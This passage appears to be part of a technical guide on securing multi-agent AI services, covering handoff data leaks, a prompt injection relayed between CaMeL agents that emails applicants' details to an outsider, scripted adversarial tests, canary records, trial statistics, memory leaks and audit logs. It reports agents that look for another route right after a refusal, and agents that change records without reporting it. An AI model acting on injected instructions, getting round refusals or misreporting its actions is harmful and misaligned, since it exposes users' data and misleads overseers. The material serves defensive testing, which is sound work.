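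The specialist disclosed restricted information to the assistant in 73 of the 90 episodes, and the assistant passed it on to the employee in 70 of those. The information reached the employee in only 1 of 9 episodes with the most cautious model, but in all 9 with four others.

The researchers had deliberately left the employee's identity and limits out of the handoff and told the specialists to give complete answers, so the disclosures alone are not surprising. But the specialists had a tool for asking the assistant questions, and the assistant could have told them who the employee was and what that person could see. They used the tool in only six episodes, always after opening the record, and asked about business matters such as the fiscal year. No specialist asked who the employee was. The tool's description didn't mention identity or permissions, which may partly explain this.

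In the 30 HR episodes, the specialists never disclosed anyone's pay, but performance ratings reached the employee in 21. The models apparently recognised pay as private but didn't check what this employee was allowed to see.

Ma and colleagues then changed the handoff to include the requester, the subject of the question and the list of fields the requester could see. A program checked these details before the specialist ran. In 20 new episodes with GPT-5.6 Sol, no restricted information reached the employee. With so few episodes, the true leak rate could still be as high as 16%.

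The assistant gave an answer in all 20 episodes, but an answer needed only one relevant keyword to count as useful. In one finance episode, the program rejected three incomplete handoffs, so the specialist never ran. The assistant instead used the public directory to answer that the budget allocation was pending, which was safe but may not have helped the user much.

The repaired specialist could still open the full record and had only an instruction to withhold the fields the requester was not permitted to see. A safer design would have the record tool read the requester's identity from a delegation token and return only the permitted fields.

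### Handoffs that lose the text's author

A handoff between agents can also turn a stranger's text into an instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents that each ran CaMeL. A user asked the coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, one of which contained an injection. The coordinator's plan didn't change, because its planning model never saw the records. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to a notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent's planning model read the injection and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

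Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that protecting each agent separately can't rule it out in a hierarchy where any tool returns untrusted text. The proof assumes that a user may ask one agent to pass a tool's result to another, which is an ordinary request.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides every handoff in two. One part contains the instruction, and the other contains data that the receiving agent's planning model can't see. The interpreter refuses any handoff whose instruction depends on a tool's output. The researchers tested it on a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents, with 949 attacks on each model in each arrangement:

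| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every attack that succeeded against the separately protected agents used boundary laundering. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without added protection, but the benchmark's attacks don't adapt to the model, and determined attackers have compromised every model in larger competitions. On the maintenance tasks, dividing the handoffs lowered the two strongest models' scores by only another 0.85 points on average, so a service that already uses CaMeL has little reason to leave its handoffs unprotected.

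With Multi-CaMeL, untrusted data can still determine which of the plan's steps run. If a plan includes refunding a customer when a message reports a fault, anyone who can write the message can trigger the refund. The interpreter can also fail to track some indirect influence. If the plan sets a value only when a ticket contains a certain word, the value may keep its trusted label even though the ticket's author determined it.

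## Testing whether the limits hold

A reviewer can test most of these limits without a model. Ordinary programs handle the tokens, tenant filters and ceilings, and they should respond the same way whether a tool call comes from a careful model, a hijacked one or a script. The review therefore starts with a script that sends every hostile call directly. Later tests with real models measure how often the agent attempts something it shouldn't and how much legitimate work it finishes.

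### A script in place of the model

If a reviewer plants an injection and the model ignores it, the tenant filter never receives a hostile call and remains untested. Baig and colleagues avoid this gap in their security analysis by assuming that the attacker controls every tool call and can also send forged requests straight to the server. A scripted adversary turns that assumption into a test:

1. The reviewer sets up a copy of the service with the live system's code and settings but invented tenants and users.
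2. The script takes the model's place in the host. It receives the list of tools and writes calls, and the host attaches credentials as usual.
3. The script tries each tool with hostile arguments, such as another tenant's invoice number, an extra `tenant_id` or an outside email address. It also calls tools missing from its list.
4. A second script bypasses the host and sends requests directly to each service.
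5. An ordinary program compares every response with the expected one.

If the service accepts calls by more than one route, the reviewer should repeat the test on each. Baig and colleagues sent the same 27 cases through a command-line tool and an MCP server, and the access decisions matched every time.

### The test table and marker records

For the accounting service, a first table might look like this:

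| Action | Anonymous caller | Alder Foods clerk | Alder Foods administrator | Bakery clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the public help pages | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Read an Alder Foods invoice | Refuse | Allow | Allow | Refuse |
| Read a bakery invoice | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Allow |
| Change a supplier's bank details at Alder Foods | Refuse | Refuse | Allow after a fresh second factor | Refuse |
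| Add a `tenant_id` to any call | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Make someone an administrator | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse, because of the agent's ceiling | Refuse |

The 8 permitted cases matter as much as the 16 refusals, because a broken service that refused everything would pass a table of refusals.

The table should also give the expected reason for each refusal. If the bakery clerk's request fails because the test token has expired, the tenant boundary is still untested. In the hotel system, 3 of 228 automated checks returned an unexpected error code, but these mismatches were harmless because the system had refused the input each time.

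To detect leaks, the reviewer plants a record in each tenant containing a string that appears nowhere else. A program can search the agent's answers for that exact string, so no second model is needed to judge them. In *AgentSecBench*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) used strings such as `BETA_CANARY_0000` to represent another tenant's secret. They also ran a harmless version of each attack and subtracted its failure rate from the attack's, to account for cases where the model produced the string for some other reason.

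The reviewer should search for markers in the tool results and the model's input as well as in the final answer. If the bakery's marker reaches the model during an Alder Foods session, the boundary has failed, even if the model doesn't repeat it.

Finding no markers doesn't prove that nothing leaked. Alpay and Alpay point out that an exact-match search would miss a paraphrase or a total. Distinctive amounts make leaks easier to spot in totals. If Alder Foods has £600 of test invoices and the bakery has one for £1,000,000, a total of £1,000,600 reveals the leak.

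### Broken tokens, empty scopes and revoked rights

The direct script should also send requests with faulty credentials:

| Credential | What it would mean if the service accepted it |
|---|---|
| None | The service doesn't authenticate callers |
| A user's name in a header, without a token | Anyone can claim to be that user |
| An expired token | A stolen token works indefinitely |
| A token with a tenant added after signing | The service doesn't check the signature |
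| A token marked as needing no signature | Attackers can write their own tokens |
| A valid token for another service | One compromised tool server can reach the others |

The hotel company's live server refused the first five kinds of faulty token, but Baig and colleagues didn't create a valid token for the test, so a server that refused every request would have produced the same results. A reviewer should send a valid token before and after the faulty ones.

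An empty list of tenants should return no rows. A list that mixes valid and invalid entries needs a more careful test. Baig and colleagues tried a list containing tenant 1, a word and an empty value, and the database returned no rows. But the test user had no records at tenant 1, so the result didn't show whether the valid entry still worked. They could have found out by first adding a marker record for that user at tenant 1.

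Surapani and colleagues propose a test of whether a service enforces revoked rights. A user authorises an agent to work for an hour but revokes the authorisation after 45 minutes, and the agent tries another query at minute 50. The service should allow the queries made before the revocation and refuse the later one, even if the agent has kept its credentials.

A short-lived token can make this test pass for the wrong reason. If the host obtained a five-minute token at minute 44, the token expires at minute 49, and the query at minute 50 fails even if revocation does nothing. So the reviewer should also try a query a few seconds after the revocation and request a new token.

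The test needs a rule for calls already in progress when the user revokes access. For example, the service might let a database search finish but withhold its result, and cancel any payment it has not yet committed.

### Showing that a test can fail

Baig and colleagues found that an earlier version of their checks recorded a fixed verdict, whatever the query returned. They changed the checks to calculate the verdict from the returned rows.

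A reviewer can catch this kind of mistake by breaking each control on purpose in the test copy. With the tenant filter off, the Alder Foods clerk's search should return the bakery's marker and the test should fail. If the test still passes, its earlier passes are not evidence that the filter works.

Testers have to judge whether a limit held from the logs of the service that handled the call, because an agent may claim to have sent an email that the mail server refused, or leave out an action it took. Some agents in the hotel experiment altered the current hotel's record and then didn't mention it.

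A test that uses server logs can miss leaks if it checks the wrong field. The researchers' first detector looked for calls that used a different session file from the one issued, and it found 5 of the 12 leaks. In the other 7, the agent had overwritten the issued file, so its location hadn't changed. Checking which hotel was active for each call revealed all 12.

A reviewer may be unable to reach a verdict if part of the log is missing. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, classifies claims as supported, contradicted or undecidable. One confirmed violation contradicts a claim that the service always refuses something, but supporting that claim requires evidence that the log captured every relevant action.

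### Tests with real models

Once the scripted tests pass, the reviewer runs the same tasks with the model the service will use. The trials should include attacks that stay within the agent's permissions. For example, a note could contain an instruction to email an invoice to the wrong recipient, where the agent is allowed both to read the invoice and to email that recipient.

To measure how well a model resists injection, the reviewer has to give it a tool through which the attack could succeed. If the tool has no tenant argument, a failed attack mainly shows that the tool works. The reviewer can put a deliberately weak tool in the test copy for this measurement, then restore the real one to test the whole service.

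Every security score should be paired with a score for how well the system handles legitimate tasks. Surapani and colleagues note that studies almost always omit the rate at which a system refuses such tasks. It is also useful to compare results with those of a trivial rule. On a benchmark Zhao describes for finding agents with too many permissions, scored from 0 to 1, a set of security rules scored 0.654 overall, while a rule that flagged every agent scored 0.601.

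### How many trials are enough

Suppose an agent fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The $3/n$ bound comes from finding the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could be as high as | Failures in 100,000 attacks at that rate |
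|---|---|---|
| 33 | 9.1% | 9,100 |
| 108 | 2.8% | 2,800 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The first two rows match the sizes of two clean sets of trials in the hotel experiment. Baig and colleagues give a bound of 10% for the 33 trials because they used a different type of interval.

If each trial takes a minute, 30,000 trials take 500 hours, or 10 hours with 50 agents running at once. One failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, so the reviewer would need about 47,000 trials to support a limit of 0.01%.

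The bound applies only to attacks like those in the test. Repeating the test 30,000 times with one hostile note gives a precise failure rate for that note but little information about other notes.

For many claims, a check of the code is both cheaper and stronger than more trials:

| Claim | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|
| No tool lets the model choose the tenant | A check of every tool's definition and of the code that looks up records |
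| Every tool uses the tenant filter | Automatic analysis of the code at each release |
| The service refuses altered tokens | A check of the signature code and one scripted test for each kind of alteration |
| Replies never reach the wrong user | A check of how the code reuses connections, and many simultaneous requests from different tenants, some cancelled midway |
| The model ignores hostile notes | Repeated trials with varied notes, and new trials whenever the model changes |
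| Clerks can finish their normal work | Repeated trials with ordinary tasks |

Baig and colleagues used automatic code analysis to confirm that every tool that reads the hotel database uses the shared query builder or, for data that belongs to no tenant, a separately reviewed list of tables. The result covers only the version they analysed, and such analysis can miss unusual code. They also compare the builder's list of tables with the live database on every run, which exposed three incorrect settings for deleted records.

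Surapani and colleagues offer a checklist of eight questions for a deployment, each requiring evidence such as a policy file, a log excerpt or a test result. They think most deployments would do badly on two of them: whether any permission depends on the model being truthful about its intentions, and whether two permitted tools could together disclose more than the task requires.

### Leaks between sessions

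Most benchmarks start each task with an empty memory, so they can't detect information carried over from an earlier task. Siu and colleagues give the example of an agent that sees an administrator's credential while debugging on day 1 and uses it for an unrelated check of a live system on day 5. If the benchmark clears the memory in between, the credential is gone and the agent passes.

A reviewer can test for this with two users:

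1. The Alder Foods clerk gives the agent a marker and a distinctive fact, such as a plan to drop Harlow Supplies in March.
2. The reviewer keeps the memory and lets the usual background jobs run, including any that merge or summarise notes.
3. The bakery clerk asks about Harlow Supplies in a new session. An Alder Foods colleague who shouldn't know about the plan then does the same.
4. The reviewer searches the stored notes, the notes retrieved for each session and the final answers.

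The test needs a distinctive fact as well as a marker, because a summary can omit the marker and still reveal the secret. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes an agent that learns one scientist's preferred methods and saves them in a shared guide. When a colleague asks about the group's work, the agent's summary could reveal the scientist's unpublished research.

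An agent can also infer something private by combining harmless notes about the same person. In an example from *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026), a user mentions an appointment date in one session and a booking code in another. A public directory later shows that the code belongs to a counselling programme at a particular clinic. All six memory systems tested in the benchmark made this kind of inference. Separating users' notes doesn't prevent it, so the reviewer should also check what the agent reveals when it writes to someone else on the user's behalf.

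### What an audit record needs

Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems. To make this possible, each tool call needs a record like this, even if the service refuses it:

| Question | Fields |
|---|---|
| Who asked? | User, tenant, role and level of assurance |
| Which agent acted? | Agent, version and any earlier agents in the chain |
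| What did it try to do? | Tool, arguments and the IDs of any records returned |
| Under what authority? | Token ID, scopes, expiry, any approval and the tenant filter applied |
| What did the service decide? | Allowed or refused, and the rule responsible |
| What led to the call? | Time, request ID, task ID and the sources of the text the agent had read |

A July draft from the IETF (2026) sets a shorter minimum of seven items, including the agent, the user, the tool and the decision. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), and replaced it with its own version. Zhao points out that the minimum still omits the arguments of a call. A record could therefore show that an agent sent an email but not who received it.

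Other omissions can make a record equally unhelpful. The hotel system logs which tables a query used but not the filters, so when a user has several hotels, a query for the wrong one looks the same as a correct query. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) notes that a basic log may show that an agent used a permission but not whether the permission was still valid at the time. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains that if a log omits refused calls, an investigator can't tell whether a successful action was a retry designed to get around a rule. In that paper's tests, checking and recording each call before it ran added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

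The host shouldn't be the only program that keeps records. *Hearsay* (2026) found that in all 16 agent frameworks it examined, the program running the agent was the only writer of the log. Digital signatures can reveal later changes to a log but can't show that an event is missing. Zhao cites an experiment from the same project with 28 planted omissions and false entries. Linking the log's entries cryptographically exposed none, while a log kept outside the host program exposed all 28. The accounting service can compare the host's log with those of the invoice service and the mail server to look for actions that appear in only one.

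The logs need the same tenant boundary as the invoices. They should identify tokens by an ID or hash, because anyone who read a full token in the log could use it until it expired.

### What a run of refusals may mean

A single refusal is often an ordinary mistake, but repeated refusals can reveal an attack or a fault:

| Pattern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| One session requests records from several other tenants | An injected instruction, or a user probing the boundary |
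| Several users' agents make the same forbidden call after reading one document | An injected instruction in that document |
| Many users lose access to one tool after a release | A missing permission or a bug |
| Refusals continue after someone loses their role | The host is still using old tokens |
| A similar call succeeds soon after a refusal | The agent may have found a way around the rule |

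The last pattern needs a quick response. Baig and colleagues report that some agents looked for another route within seconds of a refusal. After several refusals at a tenant boundary, the host should end the session and keep its input for investigation. If one document appears responsible, the service can stop agents from reading it until someone has checked it. When refusals follow a release, the permissions usually need to be repaired, and locking out the affected users would make the problem worse.

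A log with no refusals may mean that nobody has attacked the service, but it may also mean that the enforcement point or the logging has stopped working. The operator can check that both work by having a test account make one forbidden call every day and raising an alarm if the service allows the call or the refusal doesn't appear in the log.
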